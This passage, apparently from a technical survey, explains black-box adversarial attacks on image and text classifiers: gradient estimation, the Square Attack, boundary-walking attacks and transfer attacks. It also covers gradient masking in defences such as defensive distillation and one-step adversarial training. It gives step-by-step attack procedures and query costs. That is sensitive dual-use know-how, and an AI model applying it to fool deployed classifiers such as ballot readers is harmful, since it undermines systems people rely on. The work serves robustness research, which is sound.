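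In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used NES (natural evolution strategies), which also probes in opposite pairs but draws its directions from a normal distribution. They then ran PGD with the sign of the estimated gradient in place of the real one. They reported that this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier attacks based on gradient estimation. Uesato and colleagues tried both NES and SPSA and thought the choice between such methods was relatively unimportant.

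### What the estimate measures

With probes of any real size, these methods don't estimate the gradient of f itself. They estimate the gradient of a smoothed version,

f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu)]

which is the average of f over a cloud of points around x. E stands for the average over random directions u.

Ilyas and colleagues set out the reason. The average is an integral over all points in the cloud, in which each point's value of f is weighted by how likely the attacker is to sample that point. Moving x changes the weights but not the value of f at any fixed point. To differentiate the average, one therefore differentiates only the weights, whose formula the attacker knows. For normally distributed probes this gives

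∇f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu) · u] / μ

The right-hand side contains values of f, which an attacker can get by querying the model, but no derivative of f. The estimator above subtracts f(x) from each value, which doesn't change the average because u averages to zero.

The smoothed gradient can be useful when the true gradient isn't. Suppose f falls in steps, like a staircase. Its derivative is zero on each step, so backpropagation gives no direction, but probes that reach across several steps still show that f is falling. Uesato and colleagues distinguish true gradients, which describe an infinitesimally small region, from methods that measure the effect of finite changes.

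The estimate depends on the size of the probe, though. If the probes are so small that they all land on the step where they started, the estimate is zero too. A probe that is too large averages over such a wide area that it may miss the nearest way down. Finite-difference attacks can therefore also suffer from gradient masking, as *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) notes.

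### Random search: the Square Attack

The Square Attack, the black-box member of AutoAttack, uses the model's scores without estimating a gradient. It first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, raising or lowering each colour value by the full budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, choosing the sign at random for each colour. The attacker keeps the new square if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. Each attempt uses one query. The squares start at about 5% of the image's area, or 50 by 50 pixels in a typical 224 by 224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack stops when the model gives a wrong label.

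The shape matters because convolutional networks process images in small square patches. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers more of these patches than any other shape. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, with a budget of 0.05. Squares needed an average of 73 queries and a median of 11, while scattering the same number of changed pixels at random needed an average of 339. On another network, VGG-16, the median for squares was a single query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images.

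Undefended models are no harder to attack today. Javeri and colleagues ran the Square Attack with at most 1,000 queries per image and the same budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.38% of CIFAR-10 images against a ResNet-18, averaging 112 queries per successful attack, and on 99.47% of larger photographs against a ResNet-50, averaging 134. They report these figures as a baseline for a defence against query attacks, which a later section covers.

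### Walking along the decision boundary

Small changes to a correctly classified image rarely alter its label, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell which changes would help. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and gradually make it resemble the original.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which works in rounds of two moves each. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model doesn't assign to the original image's class, while a targeted attack starts from a real picture of the chosen class.

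1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. If the model still gives a wrong label, take a smaller step towards the original, and keep the result if the label is still wrong.

The image thus moves randomly along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, and gradually gets closer to the original. The attack adjusts its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, the image should stay misclassified after about half of those steps. If it does so far less often, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them.

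The Boundary Attack starts with a misclassified input and gradually moves it closer to the original, succeeding once the distance drops below ε. This differs from FGSM and PGD, which search for a misclassified input within a fixed distance ε of the original. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack ended with changes about as small as those of the best white-box attacks of the time, but it took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the change usually becomes nearly invisible long before the Boundary Attack converges.

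*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) makes better use of the labels than the Boundary Attack, which discards every step that lands on the wrong side of the boundary. HopSkipJump uses the labels from both sides to work out which way the boundary faces. It repeats the following steps.

1. Search along the straight line between the current misclassified image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image lies almost on the boundary. Ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
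2. Try many small random changes from that point and record which of them produce a wrong label.
3. Step in the average direction of the changes that did, and away from those that didn't. If the new image isn't misclassified, halve the step and try again.

The estimate in the second step is

ĝ = (1/B) Σ_b φ(x_t + δu_b) · u_b

where x_t is the point near the boundary, the u_b are B random directions of length 1, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. As δ shrinks, its average direction approaches the one in which the margin falls fastest at x_t, provided that the point is on the boundary and the margin is smooth there. In the toy model, lowering the first pixel of the original image by 0.1 didn't change the label. On the boundary, any reduction in that pixel gives "dog" and any increase gives "cat", so a label is enough to reveal the sign.

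On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about 33 seconds and 1.2 million take about 11 hours.

### What the attacks cost

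Ilyas and colleagues measured how much scores help an attacker by attacking one Inception v3 classifier with different amounts of information. All the attacks were targeted, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with the full set of probabilities and 49,624 with only the top label and its score. With labels alone it took 2.7 million, because the attack had to estimate a substitute score by checking how often the model still returned the target class after random noise was added. One commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so attacking one image would have cost about $28 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels alone.

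Label-only attacks have improved a great deal since then, but they still need more queries than score-based attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compared several label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 under fixed query limits. The table shows their success rates, using the better of the new method's two versions at each limit.

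| Queries allowed per image | HopSkipJump | SurFree | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% | 8.5% | 18.0% |
| 500 | 8.0% | 18.0% | 34.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| 5,000 | 10.0% | 52.0% | 67.5% |

HopSkipJump's 9.5% success rate after 1,000 queries is far below the 70% in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Success rates depend so much on the images, the model and the permitted distance that they are comparable only within one experiment. Even so, the best label-only attack here failed on nearly a third of images after 5,000 queries, whereas in tests by Javeri and colleagues the Square Attack failed on only 0.5% to 2.1%, depending on the model, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries.

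In a transfer attack, the attacker trains the substitute once and can then make any number of adversarial images without further queries. A substitute that takes 150,000 queries to train uses about as many as score-based attacks on 1,300 CIFAR-10 images, at 112 queries each. Transfer attacks make sense for an attacker who has many images to alter, or who must avoid sending the target a suspicious series of near-identical pictures.

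| Attack | What the target must return | What else the attacker needs | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an existing model | nothing | a similar model, or data to train one | none in advance |
| Transfer from a copy of the target | labels | a few inputs, or a way to generate them | 800 to 6,400 for digits in 2016; a budget of 150,000 for CIFAR-10 in 2025 |
| Score-based | scores | the image to alter | about 110 to 135 per image for the Square Attack in 2026 |
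| Decision-based | labels | a misclassified starting image | often thousands per image |

Scores don't always give the attacker a large advantage over a good substitute. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compared the two approaches on eleven target models, using an image generator to make natural-looking changes with no fixed ε. The strongest transfer attack left the targets with an average accuracy of 17.7%. Four of the six score-based strategies lowered it further, but only by one to six points, even with 120 queries at each active step of the generator. An attacker can also combine substitutes with queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) uses information from substitute models to reduce the number of queries a label-only attack needs.

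### Doing without the derivative at the original image

FGSM uses the derivative of the target's loss at the original image, which none of the black-box attacks needs. A transfer attack uses the substitute's derivative instead. SPSA and NES compare the target's scores at points a finite distance apart, and the Square Attack only checks whether a score has gone down. HopSkipJump estimates a gradient of the target, but at a point on the decision boundary, which may be far from the original image when the attack begins.

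Instead of the target model's gradient, transfer attacks need a substitute model that makes similar mistakes, score-based attacks need scores that vary over the distance they probe, and decision-based attacks need a path through misclassified images to one within the perturbation budget. A model can meet all three requirements even if its gradient at the original image is exactly zero.

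## How can a model hide its gradient and remain vulnerable?

The input gradient describes the loss only near one image, but an adversarial example can be anywhere within the perturbation budget. The gradient at the original image can therefore be zero, random or misleading even when the model mislabels another image a short distance away.

Papernot and colleagues used the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their examples include a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. It has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of it can still fool it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) counts a gradient as useless if it is too small or too noisy, or if it points in the wrong direction.

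A defence that masks gradients without correcting the model's underlying mistakes leaves those mistakes open to attack. According to *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a transfer attack can evade any such defence. This is a little too strong, since attacks transfer badly between some pairs of models.

### One classifier at two scales

Take a classifier with two classes, and let m(x) be its margin in logits, which is positive when the model is right. Now multiply both logits by a positive constant s. The cross-entropy loss becomes

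L = log(1 + exp(−s · m(x)))

Since s · m always has the same sign as m, changing s never changes a label. It does change the gradient:

∇ₓL = −[s / (1 + exp(s · m))] · ∇ₓm

For an image with a margin of 5, the factor in square brackets is about 0.0067 when s = 1 and about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ when s = 100. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the second factor to zero, which makes the whole gradient zero.

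Without the rounding, the scaling would not affect FGSM, because multiplying the gradient by a positive number, however small, doesn't change its signs.

The toy cat-or-dog model from the first section shows what this means for an attacker. Multiply its cat logit by 12.5, so that

m(x) = 12.5 · (3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1.5)

The original image, (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), then has a margin of 5, and the adversarial image, (0.4, 0.3, 0.7), has a margin of −2.5. Neither margin depends on s, so the s = 1 and s = 100 models both classify the original image as "cat" and the adversarial image as "dog". The table shows four attacks on the s = 100 model with a budget of 0.1.

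| Attack | What the attacker observes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | an input gradient of (0, 0, 0) | the image doesn't change |
| Transfer from the s = 1 model | the substitute's gradient, about (−0.25, +0.17, −0.08) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.7), which the target calls "dog" |
| Decision-based | the same labels as the s = 1 model gives | the same adversarial examples as at s = 1 |
| Score-based, using probabilities | "cat" at 100% after every small change | the attack stalls |

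PGD fails in the same way as FGSM if it starts from the original image. A random start helps only if it lands where the margin is below about 1, because the gradient there is large enough to store. In this example, fewer than one random start in ten lands there, and with thousands of pixels far fewer would.

A decision-based attack doesn't depend on s, because both models return the same label for every query. An attacker who uses the same random numbers against each model therefore makes the same moves.

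The score-based attacker has a harder time. At s = 1, moving each pixel by 0.01 changes the probability of "cat" to between 98.6% and 99.7%, which is enough to estimate the gradient. At s = 100, the probability differs from 100% by less than 10⁻¹⁸⁰, so the computer returns exactly 1 each time. The Square Attack, which changes pixels by the full budget, might still cross the boundary by chance in a single step, but it couldn't tell which of its unsuccessful changes had moved the image closer to the boundary. If the service returned logits instead of probabilities, both methods would work as before, because the logits would only be 100 times larger.

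Masking would therefore defeat both PGD and a score-based attack on this model, and someone who ran both might wrongly conclude that the two results confirm each other.

### Scaling in real models

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.031. The gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD achieved little. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the same attack lowered the measured robust accuracy substantially.

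In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) did the reverse with a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. They scaled up its logits until its average confidence rose from 97% to 99.98%, then ran four attacks that change words or characters. Next, they rescaled the logits to a sensible range, repeated the attacks and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident model. The table gives the model's accuracy under each attack.

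| Attack | Original model | Overconfident model | Overconfident model, attacked after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

The apparent improvement under TextFooler, from 17.8% to 54.4%, can't be real, because the two models agree on the label of every text. TextFooler uses the predicted probability to choose its word changes, so it stalls for the same reason as the score-based attack on the toy model. Text has no continuous gradient like that of pixels, so this is a good demonstration that masking can defeat an attack that never backpropagates.

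The transfer attack on the toy model worked perfectly because the substitute was an unscaled copy of the target. Raina and colleagues also transferred adversarial texts from the original model to an overconfident model they had trained separately. These texts lowered that model's accuracy, but by less than an attack that rescaled the model's own logits.

### Five ways to lose a useful gradient

Athalye and colleagues divide obfuscated gradients into three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding. The first type includes both rounding errors and steps that have no derivative. Treating saturation as a separate, fourth mechanism makes it easier to see how each one works, and sharp local curvature is a fifth.

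**Saturation.** The scaled classifier saturates at its output, but units inside a network can saturate too. A sigmoid unit maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 and about 0.000000002 at an input of 20. Brendel and colleagues describe a network trained with a penalty that pushed such units into their flat regions, which made gradient-based attacks fail.

A gradient can mislead an attacker even when it isn't zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show that rounding errors can become large relative to a shrinking gradient, depending on the gap between the two largest logits. They say this is one reason PGD tends to overestimate robustness when it uses cross-entropy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and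 proposes several ways to measure it.

**Steps without a useful derivative.** Goodfellow gives the example of a staircase function placed in front of an ordinary network:

h(x) = ceil(c · x) / c

Here "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number, and c sets the number of steps. With c = 10, pixel values of 0.469, 0.47 and 0.471 all become 0.5, so the slope at 0.47 is zero. Lowering the pixel from 0.47 by 0.1 still changes the result, because 0.37 becomes 0.4.

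With c = 255, the staircase has as many steps as an ordinary digital image has pixel levels, so it doesn't change such images. The model therefore gives them the same labels as before, including the wrong labels it gave to adversarial images, but backpropagation now gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The CLEVER method estimates how large a change a model can withstand by sampling gradients at random points near an image. Here it would find only zeros and wrongly rate the model as extremely robust.

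Developers often add rounding for reasons unrelated to security. A quantised network, for example, stores its numbers at low precision so that it can run on a phone or other small device. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) states that heavy quantisation makes gradients vanish or become chaotic, and that attackers can get round this by using a full-precision model as the substitute. It adds that these transfer attacks are often more successful against quantised models than against unquantised ones.

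**Randomness.** Suppose the toy model, at its original scale, adds a faint ripple to its cat logit:

0.01 · sin(1,000 · x₁ + φ)

The model picks a new random φ, which shifts the ripple sideways, each time it runs. The ripple can't change the logit by more than 0.01, so the model still classifies the original image (logit 0.4) as "cat" and the adversarial one (logit −0.2) as "dog". But the ripple's slope varies between −10 and +10, which often outweighs the first pixel's true slope of 3. As a result, the gradient for that pixel has the wrong sign on about 40% of runs. FGSM then raises the pixel instead of lowering it, producing (0.6, 0.3, 0.7), which the model still classifies as "cat".

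Real defences might randomly resize or shift the image, or switch off random parts of the network. An attacker who computes the gradient from a single run gets a poor estimate of the average gradient. Brendel and colleagues point out that randomness also hinders score-based attacks, because the attacker can't easily tell whether a score changed because of the edit to the image or the noise.

Long or repeated computation can shrink a gradient to zero or make it too large to store. Some defences, for example, clean an image by running it through the same process many times before classifying it. One such defence might move each pixel value halfway towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and repeat this 200 times. A pixel at 0.51 ends up at 1 and a pixel at 0.49 ends up at 0, so a change of 0.02 can move the cleaned pixel from one end of the range to the other. But each pass halves the gradient,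 so after 200 passes it is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If each pass doubled the gradient instead, it would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store.

This imaginary defence provides some real robustness, because it removes small changes to pixels that start near 0 or 1. Tramèr and colleagues note that turning handwritten digits into pure black and white gives robustness similar to adversarial training. A model can have both masked gradients and real robustness, so a zero gradient doesn't prove that a nearby adversarial example exists.

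**Sharp local curvature.** If φ is instead fixed so that the ripple's slope at the original image is −10, the model is deterministic and has a derivative everywhere. The slope for the first pixel is then 3 − 10 = −7, so FGSM always raises that pixel and fails. The gradient for that pixel is more than twice as large as before, but it reflects the tiny ripple rather than the broader slope beneath it. An attacker who computes FGSM on the model without the ripple gets the right direction.

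Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of curvature in the Inception v3 model from the second section, which was trained with one-step attacks. Its average gradient was larger than that of a standard Inception v3 (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the loss around the images wasn't flat. But the gradient was a worse guide. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the cosine similarity between the changes chosen by one-step and multi-step attacks was 0.13 for the standard model and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

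### Deliberate and accidental masking

A developer could add a staircase function or scale up the logits to stop gradient-based attacks. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, whether or not the designers intended it. Someone might add a random transformation hoping to destroy adversarial changes, and only later learn that it mainly interfered with the attack. Defensive distillation, which a later section covers, had a similar history.

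Training can also produce gradient masking unintentionally. A model trained against one-step attacks can lower its training loss by becoming robust or by making its gradient a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the Inception v3 model learned to do the latter.

Raina and colleagues traced another case to a step in one adversarial training method, which rescales each gradient to a standard size before using it to update the parameters. The model they trained this way was almost 100% confident in nearly all its predictions, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5%. After they corrected the scale of the logits, TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 18.4%, about the same as for a model with no defence.

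Sometimes the attacker's software computes the gradient incorrectly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many small steps. Standard pipelines got the gradient through those steps wrong, which made the defences seem stronger than they were. The review also cites evidence that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

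A zero gradient is equally useless to an attacker whether or not the model's developers intended it. Intent matters more to testers, because a team that has simply trained a good classifier has no obvious reason to suspect its gradients, unlike a team that has added a rounding step.

### Ballot-reading models with no defence

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found masked gradients in undefended models. They trained classifiers on greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. Their hypothetical attacker is a compromised printing company that prints bubbles that look empty but are read as marked by the counting machine. White-box attacks are realistic here because the latest US voluntary guidelines for voting systems require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks. The researchers used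 standard research models, not software from real voting machines.

In one experiment, researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on images of 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly marked or clearly blank bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. A smaller network had a zero gradient for all 500 marked bubbles but for none of the blank ones. A simple linear classifier never had a zero gradient.

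The researchers then worked through the arithmetic for two similar-looking marks.

| | Mark A | Mark B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "marked" | 49.2 | 18.5 |
| Logit for "blank" | −48.6 | −18.1 |
| Exact probability of "blank" | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | about 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Computed probability of "blank" | 0 | about 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Gradient | zero | not zero |

Mark A's probability is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision, and the calculation returned zero. Backpropagation starts from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones. For mark A, the predicted and correct probabilities are both exactly (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 0) and every gradient further back in the network is zero.

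This is the same effect as in the scaled classifier, except that ordinary training produced the scale. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, even after the model labels every example correctly, so training on an easy task can push the logits very far apart. Mahmood and colleagues add that zero gradients can become more common when PyTorch, a machine-learning library, uses its default lower-precision number format for some calculations on Nvidia chips.

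To restore the attack, they replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, which avoids the softmax function. The next table compares the two losses in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It gives the robust accuracy of two ResNet-20 models, one trained only on clear bubbles and one also trained on ambiguous marks.

| Budget | Clear bubbles only: cross-entropy | Clear bubbles only: logit difference | With ambiguous marks: cross-entropy | With ambiguous marks: logit difference |
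|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The cross-entropy figures can't be the true robust accuracies. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, such as a blank bubble with a filled one, yet the first model appears to withstand every attack. The second model appears to become more robust as the budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

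Changing the loss exposed a weakness in only some of the models. The model trained on clear bubbles withstood both versions of the attack at 8/255, so it may really be robust to changes that small. But it is poor at reading ambiguous marks, which a real counting machine has to handle. The two losses gave almost identical results at every budget for the linear classifier and CaiT, one of the two vision transformers in the study.

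Raina and colleagues had arguably reported gradient masking in a classifier without a defence a year before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed that they were the first to see it. When Raina and colleagues applied the same gradient rescaling to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, the model's accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 47.2%, but it fell to 18.8% once they corrected the logits. In the ballot models, gradient masking occurred even without rescaling, with just an easy task, a standard loss and 32-bit arithmetic.

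## Which defences resisted white-box attacks but not black-box ones?

The known cases include defences that change how a model learns and defences that clean each image before the model classifies it. The best evidence comes from studies that used both kinds of attack on the same model with the same perturbation budget. A study of nine defences used only black-box attacks and took its white-box results from other papers, so its comparisons are less direct.

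### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to copy a large network into a smaller one. A developer trains the large network (the teacher), records the probabilities it gives for each training image, and trains the small network to reproduce them. These probabilities, called soft labels, hold more information than ordinary labels. A teacher might rate a handwritten 7 as 80% likely to be a 7 and 20% likely to be a 1, so the small network also learns that this 7 looks a little like a 1.

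Nicolas Papernot and four co-authors turned the method into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Their version keeps both networks the same size and adds a temperature, T, to the softmax function:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where z is the list of logits. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The procedure has four steps.

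1. Train the teacher with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use the teacher, at the same temperature, to produce soft labels for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

Distillation seemed to work very well. It cut the success rate of an attack that changes only some of an image's pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% against a digit classifier, and from 87.89% to 5.11% against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.37 percentage points.

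Changing the temperature in the fourth step hides the gradient. Suppose the soft labels for an image are 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 would produce them at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 100 the network needs logits of 200, 100 and 0. When the temperature drops to 1, the second class gets a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the third about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can barely store the larger of these numbers and rounds the smaller one to zero. If the top class is the correct one, the gradient is therefore almost zero at the start of backpropagation.

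Carlini and Wagner measured this effect on handwritten digits in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. The distilled network is therefore a real example of the scaled classifier from the previous section. The 2015 paper had already reported that gradients vanish as the temperature rises.

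Papernot and colleagues later tested the defence against a black-box attacker. They distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each one with FGSM. The attack failed when they computed it on the distilled model, but succeeded at every temperature when computed on a substitute trained on the distilled model's labels. They attributed this to distillation shrinking the gradient around the training images, while the undistilled substitute still has a usable gradient.

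A white-box attacker can get past distillation too. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack that distillation had stopped, dividing the distilled network's logits by 100 before applying the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced a wrong label of the attacker's choice for 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation added no protection.

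The old attack had also failed when it used logits instead of probabilities, which avoids the rounding. It selects pixels that raise the target class's logit and lower the total of the others, giving every logit equal weight. It might therefore reject a pixel that would raise another class's logit from −100 to −90, even though that class's probability would stay at practically zero. Distillation made such irrelevant differences about a hundred times larger.

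The same two researchers introduced three new attacks based on logits in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). All three succeeded on every image tested against distilled networks. The attacks look for the smallest change that works and have no fixed budget, so the size of the changes matters more than the success rate. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ change was 0.013 without distillation and 0.023 with it. Distillation made attacks somewhat harder, but 0.023 is still less than the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

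They also transferred adversarial examples from an ordinary digit classifier to a distilled one. To make transfer more likely, they required the ordinary model's logit for the wrong class to exceed every other logit by at least κ (kappa). Nearly all the examples transferred between two ordinary models once κ reached about 20, but transfer to a distilled model didn't reach 100% until κ was 40. A larger κ usually requires a larger change to the image, and they set no limit on the size of that change, so the results don't show how many examples would transfer under a given limit.

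Dividing the logits by T should make FGSM work again, since it needs only the signs of the gradient, but distilled networks still resisted it. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) also reported that the defence reduced the success of FGSM. Something other than rounding must also have made the gradient a poor guide for a single large step, but the cause remains unexplained.

### Adversarial training on small changes

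Papernot and colleagues also tried their substitute attack on digit classifiers they had trained on FGSM examples. The table shows how often FGSM fooled each classifier, by training budget, attack budget, and the model used to compute the attack.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Computed on the target (white-box) | Computed on a substitute (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
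| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The black-box attack did far better than the white-box attack against the model trained at 0.15. Against the model trained at 0.3, the gap almost disappeared at an attack budget of 0.3, and the white-box attack was stronger at 0.4. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training a model to withstand small changes only masks its gradient, while training it to withstand larger ones prevents the black-box attack.

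The first half of that conclusion has held up better than the second. Every attack in the table is a version of FGSM, which takes a single step, and a low success rate for two versions doesn't show that a multi-step attack would fail. The model trained at 0.3 may have been robust, or it may have learned to resist only single-step attacks.

### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues explained how a model can learn to defeat one-step attacks without becoming robust. In adversarial training, the developer would ideally find the worst input within the budget for each training image and lower the loss on that input. This is expensive, so one-step training uses the FGSM example in place of the worst input. The training loss is then low in either of two situations:

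- L(FGSM example) ≈ L(worst input) ≈ 0. The model is robust, because even the worst input within the budget has a low loss.
- L(FGSM example) ≪ L(worst input). FGSM has become a bad way to find the worst input, so the model does well on the FGSM examples and badly on others nearby.

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum. The training loss doesn't distinguish it from the first solution. The model can reach it because its parameters determine both the label it predicts and the gradient that FGSM uses to produce examples. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer didn't intend.

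They tested the idea on the adversarially trained Inception v3 model from the second section. Its developers had trained it on a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the model considers least likely. On a standard Inception v3, this attack achieved about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained model.

Adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained model were also weaker against other models. Tramèr and colleagues found that an undefended Inception v4 mislabelled 39.2% of images when the examples were made on a standard Inception v3, but 31.1% when they were made on the adversarially trained version. This drop suggests that training had made the attack produce weaker examples. If the model had only learned to withstand strong examples, those made on it should have fooled Inception v4 as often as those made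 on the standard version.

### A random step before the gradient step

The misleading curvature lies very close to the original image, so an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack R+FGSM. It spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′))

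The gradient is the one at x′, not at the original image. The attack needs only one gradient computation, just like FGSM.

When α is half of ε, the random step moves about half the pixels the wrong way, and the gradient step only returns them to their original values. R+FGSM would therefore be weaker than FGSM against a linear model. The table shows the percentage of images that each of the two Inception v3 models mislabelled under the least-likely-class version of each attack, with a budget of 16/256.

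| Attack | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step (white-box) | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| One step, transferred from Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| Random step, then one gradient step (white-box) | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps (white-box) | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the standard model, as expected, a white-box step does more damage than a transferred one, and two gradient steps do more damage than a random step followed by a gradient step. Both results are reversed on the adversarially trained model. Replacing the first gradient step with a random one makes the attack more successful, so the gradient at the original image is a worse guide than a random direction.

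The adversarially trained model made fewer mistakes than the standard one under every attack in the table. But most of its apparent robustness to the one-step attack disappeared when the attacker took a random step first.

Adding the random step to training didn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on R+FGSM examples until it labelled more than 90% of them correctly, but its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 18.0%. This makes the low figures for the model that Papernot and colleagues trained at 0.3 weaker evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues preferred to take some of the training examples from other models, whose gradients the model in training can't affect.

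### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers still actively study one-step adversarial training because multi-step training takes much more computation. The characteristic failure of one-step training is called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes it as happening when robustness to PGD suddenly falls to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly.

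Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, caught the collapse as it happened. When Pan trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, its accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved a copy of the model every 100 batches. Between two consecutive copies, three things changed:

- accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
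- clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%;
- the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and of PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, which means that the two attacks no longer had anything in common.

A developer who watched only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have thought training was going well. Testing with a weak, three-step version of PGD would not have revealed the problem either, because accuracy under it rose to 86% while the ten-step version was breaking the model.

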